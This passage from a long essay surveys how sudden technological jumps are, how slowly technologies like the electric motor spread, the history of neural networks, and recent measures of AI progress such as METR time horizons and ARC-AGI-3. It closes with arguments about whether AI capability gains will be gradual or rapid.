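That guess may be slightly low. AI Impacts had already measured seven technologies that he rated as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three of them. But he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many.

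Sempere also estimated how often jumps happen. For each big jump except printing, he counted the years since 1750, or since the technology began if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies about a 1% chance of a jump each year among technologies that jump at all. This leaves out technologies that have yet to jump, so the true rate is probably lower. If about a tenth of technologies ever have a large, robust jump, a technology picked at random has around a 0.1% chance of one each year.

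AI Impacts also found about 0.1% a year for each of its trends. The match is probably luck, because AI Impacts selected its trends for suddenness, and some of them include thousands of years without a sudden change.

### Sudden by which measure?

Choosing a measure is harder than choosing cases, because adding more cases doesn't solve the problem. The first Atlantic cable was a jump of two thousand years' progress for a short message, but perhaps no progress for a long one. The atomic bomb was a jump of seven thousand years' progress by weight, but not clearly an advance by cost. Someone determined to find either a jump or smooth progress can usually find a measure that shows it.

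The size of a jump also depends on the curve assumed for earlier growth. British warships grew in size at an increasing rate, roughly along a hyperbola. If all ships followed that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds that optical fibre was a 27-year jump if earlier growth was exponential, and no jump if growth had been speeding up all along. The second curve fits better. Korzekwa also says he is unsure how to interpret his telecommunications example, because one smoothly accelerating curve fits more than 150 years of data.

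In January 2023 AI Impacts noted that its telecommunications study contains uncorrected errors, though they probably don't affect the conclusion. It gives a similar warning about many minor errors in the main investigation. Some of the measured jumps are plainly not advances in technology. Columbus's second voyage, for example, counts as a jump of 1,465 years, largely because he didn't know where he was going on his first. That jump is not among the ten robust cases, and Grace would be surprised if corrections changed that list by more than three entries.

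One way to limit the freedom to choose is to measure how well a product does its main job. AI Impacts sorted its trends partly on this basis. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these had 73 of the 88 substantial jumps. Six came closer to measuring how well the product did its main job, such as how well a syphilis treatment worked. These had two substantial jumps, and neither was large.

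## How long new technology takes to come into wide use

Even after a device works well, it can take decades to come into wide use. The standard example is the electric motor. Power companies opened their first central generating stations in the early 1880s. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), says that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories at the end of the century. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which follows David's account, says that their share did not reach half until the 1920s.

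### Rebuilding the factory

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft that ran through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to be near the engine and within reach of the belts, so owners stacked them on several floors around the engine, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth.

The first factory owners to use electricity replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. Productivity barely improved, according to History News Network. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without affecting the others. Devine (1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930 in *From Shafts to Wires*. He finds that electric drive saved energy, but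 that the bigger benefit was more output from the same labour and capital.

David attributes most of the delay to owners keeping steam factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $100 a year to run for each unit of output, an electric one costs $80, and building either kind adds $30 a year in interest and wear. Someone building a new factory should choose electricity, which costs $110 in total, over steam, which costs $130. But an owner who has already paid for a steam factory will keep it, because running it costs $100 and replacing it with an electric one would cost $110. If factories last forty years and the same number wear out each year, half of them will still run on steam after twenty years, even if every owner knows that electricity is better.

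By this account, factory owners mostly had good reason to wait before switching to electric power. The flying shuttle, by contrast, did not require anyone to scrap anything expensive. Part of the delay in electrifying factories may still have been avoidable, since engineers might have worked out sooner how to design a factory around small motors.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War, and they credit the new kind of factory. This speedup was the start of the fast half-century in Gordon's figures.

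David wanted to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked, computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) answered that people in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo. He also warned that the comparison has many limitations if taken very literally. The short American productivity revival of 1994 to 2004 fits his argument.

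IMF (2025) applies the same explanation to steam, which required moving workers into factories, and to computers, which required changing how firms handle administration. It adds that growth was also slow at first because the sectors that used steam were too small to have much effect on the whole economy.

### Working out when a technology arrived

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, which helps us check whether the electric motor was typical. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The paper's 2008 draft gives a mean of 47 years and a median of 35.

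Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how use grew afterwards. They have yearly figures for such things as the tonnage of ships or the number of cars. Leaving out the terms for national income, they fit a curve of this form:

log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is the year and *T* is the year the technology arrived. The last term adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to the yearly growth rate. If *c* is 1, it adds 10% a year ten years after arrival and 2% a year after fifty. So the technology probably arrived recently if its use is growing fast but the growth is quickly slowing, and long ago if growth has been steady for a long time. The number *a* moves the whole curve up or down to allow for countries that use more or less of the technology for reasons other than when they started.

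Comin and Hobijn first estimate *b* and *c* from American data and assume both are the same everywhere. They then find the *a* and *T* that best fit the data for each other country. They date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788, and estimate that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

An estimated lag is better read as a summary of how far behind a country was over the whole period than as the delay before its first ship. Japan had steamships well before its estimated date of 1901, and the curve fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet. Comin and Hobijn also discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because the curve implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

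In the draft, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

Some of the recent shortening in lags comes from how Comin and Hobijn chose their data. The data stop in 2003, and they include a country only if it has more than ten yearly figures for the technology. If we date the internet from 1983, a country had to be online by about 1993 to be included, so a lag much longer than ten years could not appear. This matters less for older technologies. A lag of a century would have shown up for the car, yet cars arrived far sooner after their invention than steamships did. So lags probably did shorten, but by less than the figures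 for the newest technologies suggest.

A technology's arrival in a country is different from its wide use there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) examines both for 25 technologies, treating a sideways shift in the adoption curve as later arrival and a downward shift as less use after arrival. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years before a technology arrived, after which developing countries used it only about 53% as intensively as rich ones.

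### Do products spread faster now?

Fink and colleagues report lags that seem to support the common claim that products now spread much faster than they used to, but they count those lags from very different events.

| Technology | Counted from | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788, a patent | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876, Bell's patent | 51 years |
| Car | 1885, the first petrol vehicle | 39 years |
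| Solar power | 1954, the first silicon cell | 56 years |
| Mobile phone | 1973, a prototype | 14 years |
| Electric car | 1973, a prototype | 37 years |
| 2G mobile network | 1991, commercial launch | 8 years |
| 4G mobile network | 2009, commercial launch | 2 years |

The steamship's measured lag is nearly sixty times as long as 4G's, but the lag for 4G is counted from when a company began selling the service, after years of development. If we count the mobile phone's lag from the opening of the first commercial cellular network, in Tokyo in 1979, it falls from 14 years to 8, the same as for 2G, which went on sale twelve years later.

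The electric car shows the opposite problem. Its estimated lag of 37 years is counted from 1973, but inventors were driving electric cars in the 1880s, so counting from the first working example would add almost a century. The end date is also doubtful. The estimate puts arrival in 2010, the year the data on electric cars begin, and the arrival dates for nearly every country in the sample fall within a few years of that. The estimate may mostly reflect when data collection began.

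Fink and colleagues also use a looser measure of adoption for mobile networks than for cars. They count cars themselves, but for 2G, 3G and 4G they count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not those people own a phone that can use it.

How fast a product spreads depends on the new infrastructure it needs at least as much as on when it went on sale. Companies could add 4G to masts they already had, and many customers already owned phones and knew how to use them. Solar power needed factories to make the panels and people to install them, and for decades it was much too expensive. Products that needed little new infrastructure could spread fast even long ago. The ballpoint pen was common within about six years of going on sale. Commercial radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and by 1930 about 40% of American homes had a set.

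ChatGPT is now the usual example of a technology that spread quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that it reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history. The two months are counted from the public launch in November 2022. ChatGPT's users also needed almost no new equipment at home, because phones, computers and networks had already spread in earlier decades.

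Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of Instagram and Netflix. They write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, named after their 2025 essay, that Instagram is of little use until your friends join and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee, whereas ChatGPT was useful and free from the first day. They add that the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users were too short for people to have changed how they work, and that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

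### Reasons to expect a slow transition

In an essay for Roots of Progress (2024), Crawford uses the steam engine to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to come into wide use in factories, and about a hundred on ships and railways. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen built his engine.

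Engineers spent much of that time improving the engine. Newcomen's engine produced an up-and-down motion, which suits a pump but not a millstone, so some factory owners used one to pump water uphill and then let the water run down over a water wheel. The engine burned so much coal that it was profitable mainly at coal mines, and it was far too heavy to move. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where a heavy machine damages the soil, so tractors came into wide use only with the petrol engine.

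Railways increased the demand for horses at first, because goods still had to get from the station to the farm or the shop. An American agricultural census noted this in 1860. Someone who judged the steam engine by the number of horses would have concluded that it was having no effect, or the opposite of the expected one.

Crawford thought the AI of 2024 was at a similar stage, good at some tasks but unreliable, with little memory and poor at planning. Those limits have eased a great deal since, which somewhat weakens his argument, because much of the wait for steam was a wait for better engines. The remaining delay is the time people need to redesign their work. Crawford also accepts that each great transition has been faster than the last, and he thinks sustained economic growth of over 10% a year is possible once the AI transition is well under way.

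Brooks is more rigid. He applies his fifty-year minimum for reshaping the economy even to the shipping container, which is a doubtful example, since the first container ship sailed in 1956 and containers carried much of the trade between rich countries by the 1980s. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, and that AI might need ten years where the car needed fifty, Brooks replied that everyone makes the mistake of thinking "this time is different". But the reader was proposing that an old trend would continue. Comin and Hobijn's data show adoption lags shrinking for two hundred years, so a fifty-year AI transition would depart from that trend.

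Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, because an ability has to pass through four stages before it changes much. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Researchers develop a language model, then a company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Some people start using the product to build simple apps. Finally, people and institutions adapt to it, perhaps until everyone expects software made for them personally.

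Each stage has its own obstacles. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that the tasks easiest to test tend to be the least like real professional work, so a model that does well in tests may not make a useful product. Users need time to learn, and the last stage often requires changes in law or agreement among many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks.

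They also distinguish deployment, which gives people access to an ability, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. Use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, because it picks the kind of model automatically. The low figure was therefore partly the result of a badly designed menu, which a company can fix quickly, and is weaker evidence that people are slow to change their habits.

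### Why it might go faster

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that courts and hospitals still mostly predict reoffending or illness with simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly for reasons of safety. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these are the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion on a phone, without the meetings, contracts, technicians and training a hospital needs when it buys a prediction tool.

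The project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, and perhaps different kinds of doctor. The gap is so wide that neither percentage is much use without the exact wording of the survey question.

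AI Futures Project also argues that AI could have enormous effects without spreading widely. Its forecasts depend mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using their own models and face little regulation, so the usual obstacles hardly apply to them. This is the strongest of the replies, because the average adoption lag doesn't show how fast the quickest adopter moves. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, though they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

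A slow start also leaves open how large the effects will eventually be. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies. Crawford would probably agree, since he expects a slow transition to a new economic era.

### What the adoption figures measure

Figures on AI use seem to support both sides.

| Figure | Value | What it counts |
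|---|---|---|
| American adults using generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | People who used it at all, however rarely |
| Government employees using AI | 51% | People who used it daily or several times a week |
| American working hours spent using generative AI, August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | Time, rather than people |

The study behind the August 2024 figures found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the computer reached 20% within three. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using each. Someone who asked AI for a single recipe counts toward the 40% as much as someone who used it all week at work.

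AI Futures Project cites the survey of government employees and a study in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Both suggest that AI use spread quickly, but neither shows how much of the work AI did.

Counting the firms that use AI can also overstate how far it has spread, because a firm counts even if it uses AI for only one task. If a fifth of firms use AI for something and the share rises by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use it in five years. Electric motors took about forty years to supply half of the power used in factories, but that is a much harder test. Profits, by contrast, can understate real gains, because competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers.

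The number of hours in which people use AI at work is a better guide to its effect on output than the number of users. The August 2024 study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures imply that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI. That is a large benefit to each user, but the overall gain was small because those hours were a small share of all working hours. Both the hours and the benefit have probably grown since.

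A firm that uses AI for more hours won't necessarily benefit in proportion. Suppose an insurer takes 40 days to settle a claim, two of which an employee spends writing the assessment. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the employee writes four times as fast, but the customer still waits 38.5 days, because the rest of the time is spent collecting documents, waiting for experts and getting approval. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find this pattern. Earlier technology has already sped up the easy steps, and regulation or other outside constraints often slow the rest.

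The insurer is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. To gain much more, it would have to redesign the process, for instance by letting software request missing documents immediately and pay small claims without a manager's signature. The employee could start using AI without asking anyone, but managers, lawyers and perhaps a regulator would have to agree to the redesign.

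Factories were slow to electrify partly because their owners would have had to write off old buildings full of shafts and belts. The insurer, however, can change its procedures without scrapping much that it has paid for, and a new insurer can design them around AI from the start. People still need time to learn, agree and change the rules, and David's history of the motor gives little guide to how long that takes on its own.

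## The prehistory and recent pace of artificial intelligence

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, took about seventy years to get from the first description to the results that made them famous. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described an artificial neuron. In its usual modern form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is high enough:

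output = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* > 0, and 0 otherwise

McCulloch and Pitts gave no method for training such neurons. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, which changes its weights whenever it gets an example wrong:

*w* ← *w* + *η* × (correct output − actual output) × *x*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of each correction. In Rosenblatt's machine, each weight was a variable resistor turned by a motor. The AI researcher Yann LeCun mentions this in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), where he argues that the history of neural networks can't be separated from that of hardware.

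The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it could tell two groups of examples apart only if a straight line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface) divided them. It could not learn the rule "one or the other but not both". A second layer removes this limit, but training the network then requires working out how much each neuron in the middle contributed to the error. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule of calculus, starting from the error at the output and working backwards a layer at a time. It finds the effect of every weight with roughly the computation of three runs of the network, whereas nudging each weight separately to measure its effect would take about one run per weight.

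Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Historians usually credit Paul Werbos with proposing that use in the 1970s, but it caught on only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their results in 1986.

Backpropagation seems to have been invented later than it could have been. The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century, and a computer of 1960 could have trained a network to learn the rule "one or the other but not both", which takes only nine adjustable numbers. If 1960 is the date it became feasible, the method came ten years later and the paper that made it popular came 26 years later. The main obstacle was apparently the lack of the idea. One reason was that early artificial neurons jumped from 0 to 1, while the chain rule needs an output that changes smoothly.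 Another was probably that nobody had much use for so small a network.

### Rebuilding a network from 1989

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. The network had about 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network to see how much of the progress since then came from better methods. The original images seem to have been lost, so he used shrunken digits from a later collection, and training took about 90 seconds on his laptop.

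His copy got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong, against 102 for the original. He then updated the methods while keeping the network the same size. A new way of scoring answers during training did not help (87 errors). A newer optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of weight, cut the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to add variety, cut them to 43. Finally, switching off some neurons at random during training (dropout) and using a simpler kind of neuron cut them to 32.

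| Methods | Training images | Errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 7,291 | 82 |
| 2022 | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 | 50,000 | 54 |
| 2022 | 50,000 | 24 |

Later methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and in 1989 they would have lengthened the training only from three days to about twelve. Using the old methods with seven times as much data removed about a third of the errors. Karpathy found no other easy gains, and thought that going much further would take a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer than was available in 1989.

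This is only partial evidence that invention is slow. The largest single gain came from shifting pictures by a pixel, which anyone could have tried in 1989. Dropout takes a few lines of code but dates from 2012. However, Karpathy already knew which changes were likely to work, and he could test them in minutes. A researcher with one workstation in 1989 could have finished only about 120 training runs in a year. Slow computers limited the number of attempts, so part of what looks like a shortage of ideas was a shortage of computing power.

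In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won over most researchers with AlexNet, a network they entered in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, roughly 6,000 times as many as LeCun's network, and learned from 1.2 million photographs, about 160 times as many images. Training took most of a week on two graphics cards sold for video games.

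A lack of data and computing power had held back work like AlexNet, and people did it soon after they had both. Nvidia made its graphics chips much easier to use for general calculation in 2007, and the ImageNet photograph collection dates from 2009. A group in Switzerland had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with a similar network on graphics cards, which also suggests that others would have built something like AlexNet at around the same time.

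### Ideas that pay off only at scale

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

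An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the sources of this gain. It compares training methods by how much computing they need to reach the same accuracy, so a method that needs a tenth as much has a tenfold gain.

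They first removed known improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below a hundredfold.

The advantage of the transformer grew with scale, however. In both designs the error, above a floor that no amount of training removes, falls as a power of the computing used, *C*. Suppose it is proportional to *C*^(−*α*) for the transformer and *C*^(−*β*) for the LSTM, with *α* larger than *β*. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the computing the transformer needs gives

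gain ∝ *C*^(1 − *β*/*α*)

where *C* is now the computing the LSTM uses. If that exponent were 0.3, for example, every thousandfold increase in computing would make the transformer's advantage about eight times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing the LSTM gives a 352-fold gain at 2023 computing levels. A better rule for dividing computing between network size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they include multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose value grows with scale, account for 88% of the total (measured in logarithms, since the gains multiply).

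The 352-fold figure is the least certain part, because the largest network trained had only 29 million weights. The figure is therefore extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in either exponent would change it a lot. The analysis also ends in 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers and has driven much of the progress since then. But the measured gains follow the same trend, rising from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one.

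If this is right, some AI ideas that look neglected were not worth using earlier. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, claims that his laboratory in Munich published many of the ideas behind the deep learning revolution within twelve months in 1990–91, which would mean a delay of twenty years or more. But LeCun's 1989 network took about 6 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to train, and the transformer's advantage was still modest at 10¹⁵. Karpathy tried a transformer about as small as the 1989 network and couldn't match the older design. A researcher who had tested such a small transformer in 1991 might reasonably have dropped it.

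Researchers today could be dropping good ideas for the same reason, since small tests won't show the value of a method that needs a bigger computer. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that progress in algorithms might slow a lot if the computing used for training stopped growing.

The measured rate of progress in algorithms also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each word, a design known as mixture of experts. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, because the new design is twice as efficient as the ordinary one at every size.

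### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of recent progress in AI comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as

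chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is a half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

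In January 2026 METR (2026) gave the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A correction two months later changed the estimates somewhat. The January trends, with the yearly growth they imply, were:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
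| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks affects these rates. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and rewritten some of the old ones. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by more than a third and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds a further distortion. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which probably explains some of the rapid growth in those years.

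The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. They could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

The bigger problem is that the tasks are now too short. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added the warning in May 2026, when it posted a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

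METR published its update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also includes tasks that need judgement, on which models do worse. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than models from a year earlier.

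### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, unlike most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons projected from benchmark scores are more than thirty times as long.

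Part of this gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, while an employee who knows the code may finish up to ten times as fast. Allowing for that still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for tasks that were unclear or impossible.

Performance on real work is improving too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. The mix of tasks may have changed, since researchers tend to hand over different work as models get better. If they handed over harder work, the figures understate the improvement.

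### One index and one fast benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can place models that took different tests on one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

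The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch measures progress of 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. The points have no natural unit, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

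Progress may be faster at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also concedes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

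Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that score highest on its index.

The fastest recent gain came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

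That score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software that controls a model's tools and what it remembers. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is the right one for comparisons. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, the same model scored 99.9%. Even on the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize let it do.

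Before the release, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The test also has little room left to measure newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

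### Comparing AI with older technologies

Doubling METR's time horizon is not the same amount of progress as doubling a ship's speed or a lamp's brightness. AI Impacts makes such jumps comparable by converting each one into years of progress at the earlier rate on the same measure. This method doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3, which is too new to have an earlier trend.

The method works on time horizons to some extent. If GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about 114 minutes when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. That model's measured horizon was 320 minutes, about ten months ahead of the trend and well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

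But hardly any model could pass that test. Ten years at the earlier rate is more than 18 doublings, or a factor of about 400,000. To be ten years ahead, Claude Opus 4.5 would have needed a 50% success rate on tasks that take one person nearly four centuries of full-time work.

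## What slow human invention implies for AI capability gains

The history of invention supports two opposite forecasts for AI. One could be called the prehistory argument:

1. Major inventions had long prehistories, and their first working versions were poor.
2. They improved in many steps, so people could see the large effects coming.
3. AI is an invention of this kind.
4. Its abilities will therefore grow gradually, and people will have plenty of warning.

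The search argument starts from the long waits instead:

1. At any time, people could build or find many things that they haven't.
2. The main reason is that they search poorly, not that a part is missing.
3. AI can search faster than people can, and across more fields.
4. Gains will therefore be rapid once AI does the research.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the search argument applies only once AI can do research. AI could improve gradually until then and very fast afterwards. Most of the premises also hold for only some inventions.

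### What a long prehistory predicts

AI certainly had a long prehistory. So did the laser, though, and it improved very quickly once it worked.

The claim that technologies improve in many steps has better support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the rarity of large jumps, then considers whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as people in all areas) is likely to be an exception. One reason to think so is that a company can copy software cheaply, so there could be millions of copies of the first AGI within weeks. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer at once, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse.

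Another reason is that a machine has to match people at every part of a job before it can replace them, and by then it may be far better at some parts. A driverless car safe enough for all roads might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that the same should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine for part of a job long before it can do the whole job.

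These replies are fairly convincing about jumps, but METR's time horizons have grown so steeply that AI could change a great deal without a jump. The prehistory argument therefore gives some reason to expect warning, but very little reason to expect slow gains.

### Does a slightly worse AI come first?

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* makes the best-known argument that there will be warning before AI transforms the world. He argues that for most things, a slightly worse version is easier to make. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will make it first. He concludes that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already changes it a great deal.

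Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Even doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in writing. Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts that a slightly worse AI will always come first, but denies that it has to matter. Its results may not be the ones that persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a bigger version.

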